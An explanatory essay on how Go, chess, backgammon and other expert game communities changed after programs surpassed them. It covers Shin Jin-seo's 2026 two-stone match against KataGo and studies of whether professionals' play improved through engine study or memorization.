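# How expert communities changed after machines surpassed them

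## What it means for a machine to surpass a community of experts

Computer programs play chess, Go, shogi (Japanese chess), checkers, backgammon and poker better than the best people. Most of these programs overtook people between the 1990s and the late 2010s. Players still hold championships and train children, and many professionals study every day with programs that can beat them. These games therefore offer the longest record of what experts do after a machine overtakes them. That record became more relevant in 2026, when AI systems began to prove mathematical theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades.

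A program is superhuman at a task when it is reliably better than the best human, on equal terms. One win is not enough, because a weaker player sometimes wins. Games in which one side starts ahead do not count, nor do games in which the human consults a program, since the competitor is then a human-machine team. In a contest between two players, a machine that reliably beats the strongest individual has surpassed everyone else as well. Mathematicians, by contrast, pool their results over generations, and they have no such contest or rating list in which a machine could overtake them.

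### Four events, four dates

"When machines beat humans" can refer to any of four events: a program first beats a champion, programs become so strong that no human can expect to win a match again, every practitioner can get such a program cheaply, or practitioners start using one in their daily work. Only the first win has a firm date, so the dates in the other columns below are approximate.

| Game | First win over a champion | Lasting superiority | Cheap access | Daily use by experts |
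|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1992 (single games; Chinook v. Marion Tinsley) | about 1996 | about 2000 | 2000s |
| Backgammon | 1979 (BKG 9.8 v. Luigi Villa) | late 1990s | mid-1990s | late 1990s |
| Chess | 1996 (one game), 1997 (match; Deep Blue v. Garry Kasparov) | about 2006 | about 2006 | 1990s, with weaker programs |
| Shogi | 2017 (Ponanza v. Amahiko Sato) | about 2015–17 | about 2015–17 | late 2010s |
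| Go | 2016 (AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol) | 2017 | 2018–19 | 2018–19 |
| Poker (two players, no betting limit) | 2017 (Libratus v. four professionals; the game has no single champion) | 2017 | about 2015, for programs that solve single hands | about 2015 |

Good backgammon programs reached ordinary players some fifteen years after the 1979 program won a short match in which, as its author Hans Berliner acknowledged, the dice favoured it. In chess the wait was about a decade. Deep Blue was a special-purpose IBM machine that nobody could buy, but Deep Fritz, which beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006, was a commercial program for ordinary computers. Shogi players could already download very strong programs by the time a reigning title holder lost to one. Poker professionals were studying with commercial solvers even before any program had beaten top players at the no-limit game.

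Go went through all four events in about three years. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes AlphaGo, made by Hassabis's company DeepMind, as the first program to defeat a Go world champion. It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. A stronger version won 60 online games without a loss and then beat Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, 3–0 in 2017. Other companies soon had programs that professionals could not beat. In January 2019, Aju News reported that Shin Jin-seo, then 18 and South Korea's reigning champion, had become the fifth professional to lose to HanDol, a program from the Korean game publisher NHN Entertainment. Shin expected his generation to find it hard to win even if they worked at it.

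DeepMind never released AlphaGo. Players instead used free programs, above all KataGo, which David Wu began as a research project at the trading firm Jane Street. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo started from scratch in 2019 and, after 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, matched a Facebook program that had needed thousands. It used about one-fiftieth of the computation. Anyone can download KataGo, and Korean professionals now train with it more than with any other program.

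These dates affect any before-and-after comparison. A researcher who dates the change in Go from March 2016 includes about two years when few professionals could practise with a superhuman program. Any effect in those years has to come from the shock of the defeat or from studying AlphaGo's published games.

### Engines, opening theory and ratings

An engine is a program that plays a game or rates its positions. Most engines search through possible continuations and judge how good the resulting positions are. The American Go teacher Nate Morse thinks the machine's advantage in Go lies in its judgment, although people tend to assume it lies in the search. In an August 2026 interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, he said that, in his opinion, Shin calculates sequences at least as well as KataGo but cannot match its judgment of the positions at the end of them. A human can see two lines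 of play that both seem to win by about eight points and have no dependable way to choose between them.

Engines also changed opening theory, a community's shared knowledge of good first moves. Go players call their standard corner sequences joseki. Professionals memorise long sequences, many of which they have checked beforehand with the engine KataGo. KataGo has no stored list of joseki and works out its moves afresh.

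To express how far apart two players are, chess and many other games use the Elo rating, a number for playing strength. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. If the stronger player is *d* points ahead, the formula predicts that player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In chess's Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91 points per game. Over a hundred games, the weaker player should score about nine points, perhaps from eighteen draws. With a 1,000-point difference, the stronger player's expected score is about 0.997, so the weaker player should score one point in roughly 317 games. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, and computer rating lists place the engine Stockfish above 3,500. The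 two scales match only loosely, because engine ratings come from games against other engines.

Elo measures skill poorly when the gap is this wide. If an engine is rated 1,000 points above a human and they play a hundred games without draws, the human has about a 73% chance of losing all of them. A 100–0 score would therefore do little to distinguish a 1,000-point gap from a 2,000-point one.

When one side wins every game, a handicap, or head start for the weaker side, can measure the gap between them. The organisers increase the head start until both sides win some games, and its size then shows how large the gap is. In chess, the stronger side can give up a piece. In Go, the weaker player takes Black and places extra stones on the board before play begins. Go results also have a natural unit, points of territory, because the player with more of them at the end wins. In an even game, White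 receives about 7.5 points as compensation for moving second. In a two-stone game, Black starts with two stones on the board and White receives only half a point. Lantz's interview with Morse puts the value of this head start at 18 to 18.5 points.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

In July 2026 Shin, by then the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul, with a handicap of two stones on the board before KataGo moved. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, didn't mention the handicap.

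Before the match, Shin called it impossible to beat AI in an even game today, according to 이 (2026) in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*. He thought three stones would favour him and two were worth a try. But the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) that he had never won at two stones in training and had won only with three.

The other conditions also helped him. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. It ran on four consumer graphics cards (RTX 3090s) with a total of 96 gigabytes of memory. The rules also barred KataGo from calculating during Shin's time, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Engines can normally use an opponent's thinking time to prepare their replies, so the ban removed hours of computation from each game.

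Shin resigned the first game, on 17 July, after 245 moves. KataGo's third move was so unusual that he felt his preparation had become worthless, and he said afterwards that he had wanted to ask for a restart. He had hoped to keep a lead of about 13 points through the middle of the game and into the final phase. He played cautiously, his lead shrank, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead.

Shin won the second game, on 19 July, by 4.5 points in 290 moves. The technology site IT之家, in *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), described how he steered the lower right corner into a huge joseki that lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board. That left KataGo fewer open areas in which to make up the deficit. Morse thinks Shin could do this because he already knew the right answers in that corner from studying with KataGo. Later Shin attacked in the centre, and his estimated chance of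 winning dropped from 99% to 89% before he found the moves that settled the game.

Shin won the third game, on 21 July, by 11.5 points after 221 moves (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). He avoided large fights and built up territory.

Other professionals do much worse with the same two stones. On an online Go server, professionals regularly play two-stone games against FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent. Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90% of these games, and slightly fewer against the very best players. When a professional wins, the margin is usually between half a point and 3.5 points. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) cites a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo that KataGo's earlier two-stone results against professionals were similarly lopsided.

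Three games cannot show how much better Shin is than his colleagues, because they cannot separate his skill from the effect of the clock and the settings. If his true chance in each game had been 10%, he would have won at least two of three only about 3% of the time, so his chance under these conditions was probably higher. But the games against FineArt are casual, with one minute per move, while Shin had five hours and a large prize to play for. Morse also believes that the organisers had toned KataGo down. The program has a mode for handicap games, which its developers trained by playing a version that could examine many continuations against one that could examine few. In that mode it plays aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will struggle to refute. Morse thinks the mode would have made the second game harder for Shin, and that he might have lost it.

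The match showed a gap of roughly two stones between the best human and the engine. At the start of the second and third games, the engine estimated that Shin led by 18.5 points and had a 99% chance of winning. Taken at face value, this means that a player of KataGo's strength in Shin's position would win about 99 of 100 games against an equal opponent. Shin lost the first of the three games, giving up his whole lead. He won the other two, but gave back 14 of his 18.5 points in the second and 7 in the third.

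Shin would probably lose an even game by more than the seven or so points that simple subtraction from the third game suggests. Morse raised a version of that estimate but did not believe it. Shin gave up some of those points deliberately, choosing safe moves that lost a little but left a simpler board, and only a player who is already ahead can do that safely. In an even game he would have to enter the complicated fights he avoided for most of the match.

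A program can be superhuman on average and still err in unusual positions. Tony Wang and other researchers showed this by finding that KataGo misjudged certain groups of stones that encircle others. Shin, however, won by knowing the engine well and protecting a lead, and Morse says those wins did not depend on that weakness.

KataGo also has little room left to improve, if Morse is right. He estimates that it is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, because the top engines beat one another so narrowly. He has heard that the sponsors want to repeat the match every year against the top-ranked player and restore KataGo's disabled features step by step. Next year's version may play in handicap mode and calculate during its opponent's time, with the head start still at two stones.

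## Whether players became more skilled

Ratings and game results cannot show whether a whole community has improved, because they only measure players against one another. If every professional got better by the same amount, their scores against one another and their Elo ratings would stay the same.

Researchers measure decision quality by how much a player's move lowers their chance of winning compared with the engine's best move. If the engine estimates that the player has a 52% chance of winning after its preferred move and a 49% chance after the move the player chose, the loss is three percentage points.

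Measuring skill by comparing players' moves with an engine's only works if the engine is superhuman, as Shin, Kim and Kim argued in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020). If the engine is no stronger than the player and they disagree about a move, nobody can tell which is wrong. An engine that beats everyone is right far more often, so if people's moves come closer to its own, they have probably improved. The same version of the engine can also score games from 1950 and 2021, which lets researchers compare players from different eras by the same standard.

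The engine used as the standard still falls short of perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) matched KataGo against a program that solves endgame puzzles exactly, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of the matches. Averaging over millions of moves removes an engine's random errors but not a consistent bias towards one kind of move.

Results can also be a poor measure of decision quality. From July 2018 to October 2020, Magnus Carlsen played 125 elite chess games without a loss, winning 42 and drawing 83. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared his moves with an engine's and found that 2018 and 2019 were among his best years, but slightly below 2012–13. During the unbeaten run he often gave up material for long-term advantages, a style that most players avoid because the outcome is uncertain.

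Players can have good reasons to choose a move that an engine ranks second or third. According to *Game Intelligence* (2023), which covers more than a billion chess moves, elite players all prepare with engines, so they know the top moves and often draw when they play them. A slightly worse move may lead to a position the opponent hasn't prepared for. An engine may also rate a position highly because of a long, exact sequence that only an engine would find, and *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that such evaluations often have little practical value for people.

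### The gap between human and engine moves

Shin, Kim and Kim called their measure the Human–AI Gap. For each move they calculated:

gap = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the human's move)

Here V is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning. The study applied the formula to 1.3 million moves played by Korean Go professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, using the free engine Leela Zero to estimate V. The average gap was 3.49 percentage points and the median was 1.68, so a minority of bad moves made up much of the loss.

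Two checks suggest that the gap reflects quality of play. Winners had an average gap of 3.43 points, and losers averaged 3.88. In 2020, a 13-year-old professional confessed to using an engine during an online tournament game. Her average gap over her first 50 moves in that game was 1.02, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other professional games.

The gap also helps date the change in Go. Leela Zero came out in October 2017, 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The professionals' gap hardly changed during those months, but it fell markedly once they could download an engine and see its candidate moves and its evaluations of their own. So the shock of the defeat and AlphaGo's published games seem to have done little to improve play.

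### Seventy-one years of professional Go

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim, now working with Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths, published a study of a much longer period, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using KataGo to simulate 10,000 game patterns for each move, or 58 billion in total. Professional games usually last more than 200 moves, but the researchers used only the first 60 because their earlier work had found the improvement in the early part of the game.

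Their Decision Quality Index is the Human–AI Gap turned upside down, so that higher is better:

index = 100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the human's move)

The move that cost three percentage points in the example above would score 97. One index point is one percentage point of winning chances.

The researchers took each player's median score for each year and estimated how far each year lay above or below 1950, after allowing for lasting differences between players. The yearly estimates stayed nearly flat for 66 years and then climbed. According to a press report that the forum member Knotwilg translated in *AI makes humans better*, the figures were between −0.2 and 0.2 points from 1950 to 2015, and about 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. The researchers also noticed that the quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen back. They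 suggest that players may have discovered better openings but dropped them because they could not tell how good the openings were.

The flat stretch is weaker evidence that players had stopped improving than it looks. Because the model allows for lasting differences between players, it mostly compares each player's performance across years. If each generation started out better than the last and then stayed at the same level for life, the model would treat that progress as a difference between players, and the yearly line would still be flat. The rise after 2016 does not have this problem, since the same people were playing better than they had a few years before.

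Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) independently reached a similar result in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making*. They examined 749,190 professional moves from before and after the first public release of a strong Go program and found a clear improvement, especially early in the game.

### Were the new moves better?

The 2023 paper's title credits the improvement to novelty, which here means how early a game departs from every game recorded before it. In each game, the researchers identified the "novel move", the first move that made the sequence of moves differ from any earlier one in the database, and subtracted its number from 60. A game whose novel move is move 10 scores 50, and one whose novel move is move 15 scores 45.

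This Novelty Index tends to drift downwards, because the archive keeps growing and a game has to go further to be new. After 2016–17 it rose sharply instead. Professionals were leaving the record earlier, even with more games on record. (That does not settle whether their openings became more varied, since many players can leave the record in the same direction.)

The researchers then asked whether novel moves were good ones. Leaving out the allowances for each player and for the move's position in the game, their regression was:

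index = 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × (After × Novel)

"After" is 1 for moves from the period of superhuman AI and 0 for earlier ones. "Novel" is 1 for the move that takes a game out of the record and 0 for every other move. The last term applies only when both are 1. Adding up the terms gives four kinds of move, here measured against an ordinary move from before superhuman AI:

| | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
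|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |
| Novel minus other | −0.608 | −0.093 | +0.515 |

Novel moves used to be about 0.6 points worse than other moves. They have since improved almost twice as much as other moves and are now about 0.09 points worse.

Novel moves are still worse than known moves, though popular accounts make it sound as if this has reversed. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that novel moves contributed more than known moves to decision quality after AlphaGo. City University of Hong Kong's *Unleashing human potential*, Shin's summary for the university, links the novel decisions to higher quality. Both statements are defensible if they refer to the size of the improvement.

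A bigger problem with the title is that about 97% of the improvement comes from moves that the researchers did not class as novel. Each game has only one novel move, so novel moves make up about one in 60 of the moves in the data. Across 60 moves, the total improvement is 59 × 0.598 + 1.113, or about 36.4 index points, and the novel move accounts for 1.1 of them.

Many of those other moves were also played on boards nobody had recorded before, because more than half of all novel moves come before move 10 and every move after them counts as "other." Players who felt free to abandon old patterns may also have played better for the next 50 moves. The regression doesn't test that, and the researchers list whether AI improved decisions by increasing novelty as an open question.

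### What memorization can explain

Perhaps the players simply memorized what the engine does. Shin and his co-authors took this possibility seriously and tried to rule it out.

The rise was similar after excluding every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total. Copying the engine's first choice therefore cannot fully explain the rise, but players could also have memorized its second or third choice, which may be almost as good.

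In a widely read essay, Henrik Karlsson later treated the 40% figure as a share of the improvement, but it is the share of all moves on which human and engine agreed. He also wrote that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest players had been before AI. He later corrected this second claim, because he had mistaken the margin of error around the average for the spread between players.

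Next the researchers split each game into blocks of ten moves. By move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any previously recorded game, so players could hardly be reciting a whole game from memory. Quality rose in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first 20. This is good evidence that memorized whole-board sequences were not the only cause, but it does not show whether players were using memorized sequences in one corner.

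Players' replies also improved when the opponent had just departed from the engine's line. A player who had memorized only that line would have no prepared reply at that point. Memorizing a single best sequence therefore cannot explain the improvement, although memorizing answers to common deviations could.

The researchers repeated the novelty analysis, counting only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. After 2016–17, games still departed from previously recorded play at an earlier move. The researchers then added to the record 600,000 moves from games an engine played against itself, dated just before superhuman AI arrived, so that humans who repeated those sequences would not count as original. The trend barely changed, but at 60 moves a game, the added moves cover only 10,000 openings, and professionals could have found many others on their own computers.

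### A competitive player's objection

A competitive Go player writing as tuesdaybornwhale published *Can superhuman AI help us improve*, a critique of the study, in 2025. The player accepts the data and the index but thinks the tests for memorization are based on a misunderstanding of how people memorize Go.

Go players memorize sequences of moves in the corners, whereas chess players can memorize whole positions. Early in a Go game the corners hardly affect one another, so two players can combine familiar corner sequences into a board that nobody has ever seen. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's own practice games, the board at move 7 matched none in a database of 80,000 games. Yet through move 36, both players had made only moves they had memorized for that part of the board. The critic estimates making only five to ten real decisions before move 60 of a typical tournament game.

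Players may also have memorised moves that differ from the engine's favourite. According to tuesdaybornwhale, the engine usually rates more than ten moves about equally in the opening, and experts know many of them. A player may therefore reply from memory even when the opponent picks the engine's fourth choice.

This objection is valid for all of these tests. They can detect a player who recites whole games or always copies the machine's first choice, but not one who has learned a few hundred better corner sequences. A better test would measure improvement separately for moves inside and outside well-known corner patterns.

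Players may still have improved. Someone who has learned a better corner sequence loses less by playing it, and needs no help at the board to do so. Professionals memorized such sequences (joseki) long before engines existed. But tuesdaybornwhale goes further and reads the data as showing that AI has had minimal impact on human performance. Whether this is right depends on how large the improvement is, whether it extends to the later and more decisive parts of the game, and whether AI caused it.

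#### How large is it?

The average gain of 0.6 percentage points per move is larger than the 0.45 points that separated winners from losers in the Korean data, though the comparison is rough because the Korean figure comes from a different engine and a longer stretch of the game. Over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60, a player who chose like a professional of the AI period would lose about 18 percentage points less than one who chose like a professional from before it.

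The improvement in opening play is easier to judge in points of territory. On tuesdaybornwhale's home computer, increasing White's compensation from 6.5 to 7.5 points raises White's chance of winning on an empty board from 44% to 60%. One point of territory is therefore worth about 16 percentage points at the start of an even game, and the whole opening improvement is little more than one point.

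A one-point lead is a large advantage for KataGo, which gives little back afterwards, but a much smaller one between humans. Even Shin Jin-seo gave back 14 points in one of his wins over KataGo. So a professional who gained a point in the opening would win somewhat more than half the games against an otherwise equal opponent from 2015, but far less than 68%.

The estimate could be too low. Bilalić and colleagues say the gain in Choi and colleagues' study levelled off at two percentage points within two years, over three times as much. If a gain of that size held for all 30 opening moves, it would be worth nearly four points of territory, which is still far less than a two-stone handicap.

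#### Does it reach the later game?

According to tuesdaybornwhale, the most discouraging result is that play has not improved after move 60, when games are decided. The 2023 study covered play only up to move 60, so it can neither support nor refute this claim. The claim rests on earlier work, particularly *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), a revised version of the 2020 paper.

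That version counts each player's moves separately. It found an improvement in a player's first 50 moves, which reach to about move 100 of the game, and none after that. The 2023 paper cites the same work for gains in moves 1 to 60, and its own block-by-block results show gains only up to move 50. The improvement seems to stop between moves 50 and 100 of the game. If it lasts until move 100, it covers some of the fighting that tuesdaybornwhale considers important, but even then it leaves out more than half of a normal game.

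The critic also wondered why the largest errors appeared between moves 30 and 60 if the hard decisions come later. Counting each player's moves separately would explain this too, because a player's moves 30 to 60 are roughly moves 60 to 120 of the game.

The flat line in the later game probably deserves little weight, because win rate is a poor measure of late moves. When one side is almost certain to win, a clumsy move barely changes the win rate, but when the game is close, a one-point slip can lower it by 15%. If both players now come out of the opening in better shape, more games may be close at move 100. The same middle-game mistakes would then lower the win rate more than they used to, which could hide a real improvement. Shin and his colleagues also warned in 2020 that Leela Zero scored endgame moves inaccurately, because it used Chinese rules for White's compensation while the Korean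 games used other rules.

Measuring play in points instead of win rates would avoid most of these problems. Morse told Lantz that engines before KataGo gave a win rate but no estimate of the score, and that its point estimates made KataGo so useful for study. The published studies all use win rates. tuesdaybornwhale's pessimism about the middle game is reasonable, but it will remain unproven until somebody compares how many points professionals lost per move after move 100 in games from before and after 2017.

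#### Did AI cause it?

A rise that begins just after the release of Leela Zero could still have another cause. The best evidence on this comes from South Korea, where men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Go professionals had neither the time nor the computers to study with an engine while serving, so Shin and colleagues used those who were serving when the programs appeared as a comparison group. They subtracted the change in this group's Human–AI Gap from the change among players with access to engines.

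After the open-source engines arrived, the gap fell by 0.278 percentage points per move more for players with access than for those without (standard error 0.094). Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero, the extra fall was 0.076 (standard error 0.133), which is not distinguishable from zero. Military service itself does not seem to explain the result, because it made no measurable difference to the moves of players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory (0.081, standard error 0.090).

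The comparison is limited because soldiers could enter at most one tournament a month, so their averages rest on few games. They were also cut off from colleagues. This mattered little in 2015, because openings were changing slowly, but by 2018 they were missing a year or two of new ideas circulating among professionals. The study cannot show how much players learned from their own engine and how much from others who had one. In both cases the ideas came from the engines, and no other explanation fits the timing and the soldiers' results as well.

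Players may also have moved closer to the engine's preferences without getting stronger. Someone who studies with KataGo every day will come to make similar choices among nearly equal moves, and KataGo is also used to rate those moves. Ratings from Leela Zero showed an improvement too, but the two engines learned the game in much the same way and may share biases. Match results can't settle this, because nearly everyone gained access to the engines at the same time. The worry is far-fetched for large errors, since the engines couldn't win as they do if they evaluated those badly, but it is harder to dismiss for differences of half a percentage point.

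### Chess improved earlier and more slowly

Chess players were improving long before engines were strong enough to be useful. In *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning*, Ribeiro, Mendes and colleagues (2013) traced White's advantage through more than 70,000 high-level games from over 150 years. The average advantage grew to 0.17 pawns, which they interpreted as players gradually learning to use the first move. This evidence is indirect, because a measure of White's advantage over Black can't show whether both sides improved or declined together. But the trend goes back too far for computers to have started it.

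Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth estimated chess players' strength from their moves alone and reported in 2011 that a given Elo rating had corresponded to much the same quality of play since the 1970s. If so, the rise in the top human rating from 2720 in 1985 to 2872 in 2013 reflects better chess and not just rating inflation.

The study by Bilalić and colleagues is the closest chess equivalent to the Go research. They used the engine Stockfish 16 to score over 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021. The moves came from the games of each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors (under 20) and top 20 seniors (over 65) by rating, and their opponents played about half of the moves. The study's measures included the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice and an accuracy score that gives little weight to errors in games already decided.

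Among the top 20, quality of play was steady until the mid-to-late 1990s. It then rose until the early 2010s, levelled off, and dipped at the end of the decade. The best juniors had been improving since 1985, with a sudden jump around 1999. Seniors improved from the mid-2010s, although there is little early data on them.

Chess professionals improved most while machines were catching up with them and pulling ahead, a different order of events from Go. The best commercial program reached 2712 Elo in 2002 and 2872 in 2006, which put it level with the best human. Elite accuracy had started rising several years before that, when engines were strong enough to be useful but could still lose to a champion. It stopped rising a few years after engines became unbeatable.

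The internet and large game databases arrived in the 1990s along with engines, and anyone with a computer could then study games that had once required a good library or a Soviet trainer. Bilalić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the yearly strength of the best available engine and the accuracy of the top 20 players, but any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate. They call their evidence on the 1990s largely circumstantial. A study they cite, by Gaessler and Piezunka, comes closer to isolating the effect of chess computers. In the 1980s, West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who could not. Only players weaker than the computers benefited, which fits the late start of improvement among elite players.

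The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a 2020 study of world champions and their opponents, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners reported that the share of optimal moves rose by more than 8% between about 1995 and 2010. Bilalić and colleagues found a rise of only about 2% for the top 20 players over the same years. They suspect the results differ because a study of world champions follows only a handful of people at a time.

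Engines based on neural networks transformed Go, but the accuracy of top chess players did not visibly improve after these engines appeared. AlphaZero's games began to appear in December 2017, and Leela Chess Zero, a free engine of the same kind, followed in 2018. In 2020 and 2021 the players' accuracy fell, perhaps because of faster time controls or because they were playing from home during the pandemic. In their introduction, Bilalić and colleagues credit AI with marked improvements in the late 1990s and the late 2010s, but their results show no improvement in the late 2010s and a sudden jump in the 1990s only for juniors.

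They plausibly attribute the contrast with Go to the strength of the programs players already had. Chess players had engines rated about 200 points above the best human, and the new ones added fewer than 30 points. In Go, the best program before the AlphaGo family was rated around 2000 when the top human was rated near 4000, and AlphaZero then passed 5000. Go professionals went from having no useful machine teacher to having a superhuman one in a couple of years, and they had more left to learn than chess players did.

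The results also differ partly because the studies covered different parts of the game. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of every chess game because elite players know them by heart. Shin and his colleagues kept only the first 60 moves of every Go game, where players rely most on memory. If the Go researchers had skipped the opening, they would probably have found little improvement, and researchers who studied only chess openings might well have found more than Bilalić and colleagues did.

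## Whether players copied the machine or understood it

Go professionals improved most in the opening, the easiest part of the game to memorize. Shin and colleagues ran memorization tests but could not determine from them whether the players also understood the game better. Memorized corner sequences alone would be little help on an unfamiliar board.

A player can gain three things from an engine. The first is a memorized move for a position the player has already studied. The second is a general principle, a rule the player can put into words and apply to new positions. The third is better judgment, a more accurate sense of who is ahead and by how much, which a player can have without being able to explain it.

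To distinguish copying from understanding, a researcher could test players before and after several months of study with an engine, and compare them with players who studied without one. Some test positions would come from the study material. Some would be studied positions with one distant stone moved, so that the familiar answer became a mistake. Others would be new positions in which an idea from the study material still worked. In a final set, the players would estimate the score instead of choosing a move.

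| What the player learned | Studied positions | Altered positions | New positions, same idea | Estimating the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized moves | better | no better, perhaps worse | no better | no better |
| A general principle | better | better, if the principle covers the change | better | little better |
| Better judgment | better | better | better | better |

The researcher would also ask players for their reasons, because someone who has learned a principle should be able to state it. Several of the studies below cover part of this test, but none covers all of it.

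### Backgammon's new openings

Backgammon players faced this question about twenty-five years before Go players did. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. After 1.5 million practice games, one version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

TD-Gammon played some of the most common opening rolls differently from experts. With 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, most strong players used the 1 to "slot", which means putting one checker on their own five-point. They hoped to add a second next turn and hold one of the most valuable points on the board. The opponent could hit the lone checker with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, and the player would then lose 20 spaces. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to separate the two rearmost checkers. If the opponent hit one of those, the player lost only a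 space or two.

Players settled the argument with rollouts, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and averages the results. Splitting the back checkers did better in the rollouts, and during the 1990s tournament players largely gave up the slot. Later, stronger programs rate the two plays about equal with a 2-1, but still rate the split higher with a 4-1 or 5-1.

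Players justified the new plays by pointing to the ground lost when the opponent hits a slot and the chance of making a safe point on the opponent's side. But they had known about both while they were still slotting, and they had explained the slot just as fluently. The programs changed how much weight players gave each consideration, which is closer to better judgment than to a new principle. Kit Woolsey, one of the leading players and analysts of the time, thought TD-Gammon's positional judgment was far better than his own, especially in choosing between bold and safe plays.

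### Chess computers as practice partners

Some players improved with machines that explained nothing. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied the dedicated chess computers of the 1970s and 1980s, which suggested one move and gave no further information. Players learned from them mainly by playing against them.

Western Europeans could buy these machines from 1977, when the first cost about $200 (roughly $1,000 in today's money). Soviet players had to wait until 1989. The researchers used this delay to compare how players' performance changed with and without access. Their data covered 20,000 players and 500,000 tournaments between 1970 and 2000.

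The result is more convincing because only players weaker than the machines benefited. Western and Soviet chess differed in many ways besides computers, but more tournaments or better magazines in the West would probably have helped strong players too.

Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that the computers relieved a shortage of human training partners. A talented player in a small town could now have a decent game every evening. The machines were an imperfect substitute because they did not make human mistakes, so playing them gave no practice in punishing such mistakes. Players could not have improved merely by repeating a computer's moves, since tournament opponents would soon have taken them into other positions.

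### What Go professionals gained

Go engines gave players far more to copy. They show three to five candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the likely next five to ten moves. Choi and colleagues studied what professionals learned from this. They used Leela Zero to score every move by 1,241 players in the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. They then compared games before and after February 2017, when an update to an earlier program, Leela, gave the public its first superhuman Go engine.

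Before the update, the average move lowered a player's chances of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards the loss was 0.756 points smaller. The improvement grew from about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after the release to about 1.3 by the end of 2019. That is well below the two points that Bilalić and colleagues attributed to this study. Over the 15 opening moves each player makes, a gain of 1.3 percentage points per move would be worth a little more than one point of territory, similar to the gain in Shin and colleagues' data.

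Large mistakes became about a third less common, falling from roughly one in every six openings to one in nine. Choi and colleagues counted a large mistake whenever a player's chance of winning fell by at least ten percentage points from one of their moves to the next. The biggest drop in each opening also shrank by about a fifth, from around 6.5 points to 5.1.

Players also chose the engine's top-ranked move more often. Here the researchers compared players under 27 with older ones, expecting the younger group to have used engines more. The share of moves matching the engine's top-ranked move rose 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones. The share matching any of its top five moves rose only 1.8 points more. Choi and colleagues suggest that people who study with an engine tend to learn its top-ranked move. Memorization would produce this pattern, but better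 judgment might too, because players with better judgment also find the best move more often.

Young players' move quality also improved more, by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move. They won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015–16 and 58.5% in 2017–19. After adjusting for rank and lasting differences between players, the researchers estimated the younger group's extra gain at 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of that gain. The rest could have come from better play later in the game or from young players' normal improvement.

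Differences by skill were smaller. Players in the top tenth reduced their average loss by up to 44.8%, and those in the bottom fifth by up to 49.3%. Professionals in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo had been much lower.

The two studies largely agree, although Choi and colleagues contrast the chess computers with Crazy Stone, a weaker Go program released in 2015 that brought no measurable improvement. Every professional was far stronger than Crazy Stone, and the chess computers had not helped players stronger than themselves either. A superhuman engine is stronger than everyone, so players at every level could learn from it.

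The strongest evidence about copying comes from later in the game, when players run out of memorized moves. The younger players' extra gain averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 over the first 180. Most of that decline comes from averaging the early gain over more moves. If the gain had stopped at move 30, the 180-move average would have been 0.034. The higher actual average implies an extra gain of about 0.02 points per move between moves 31 and 180, a tenth of the gain over the first 30.

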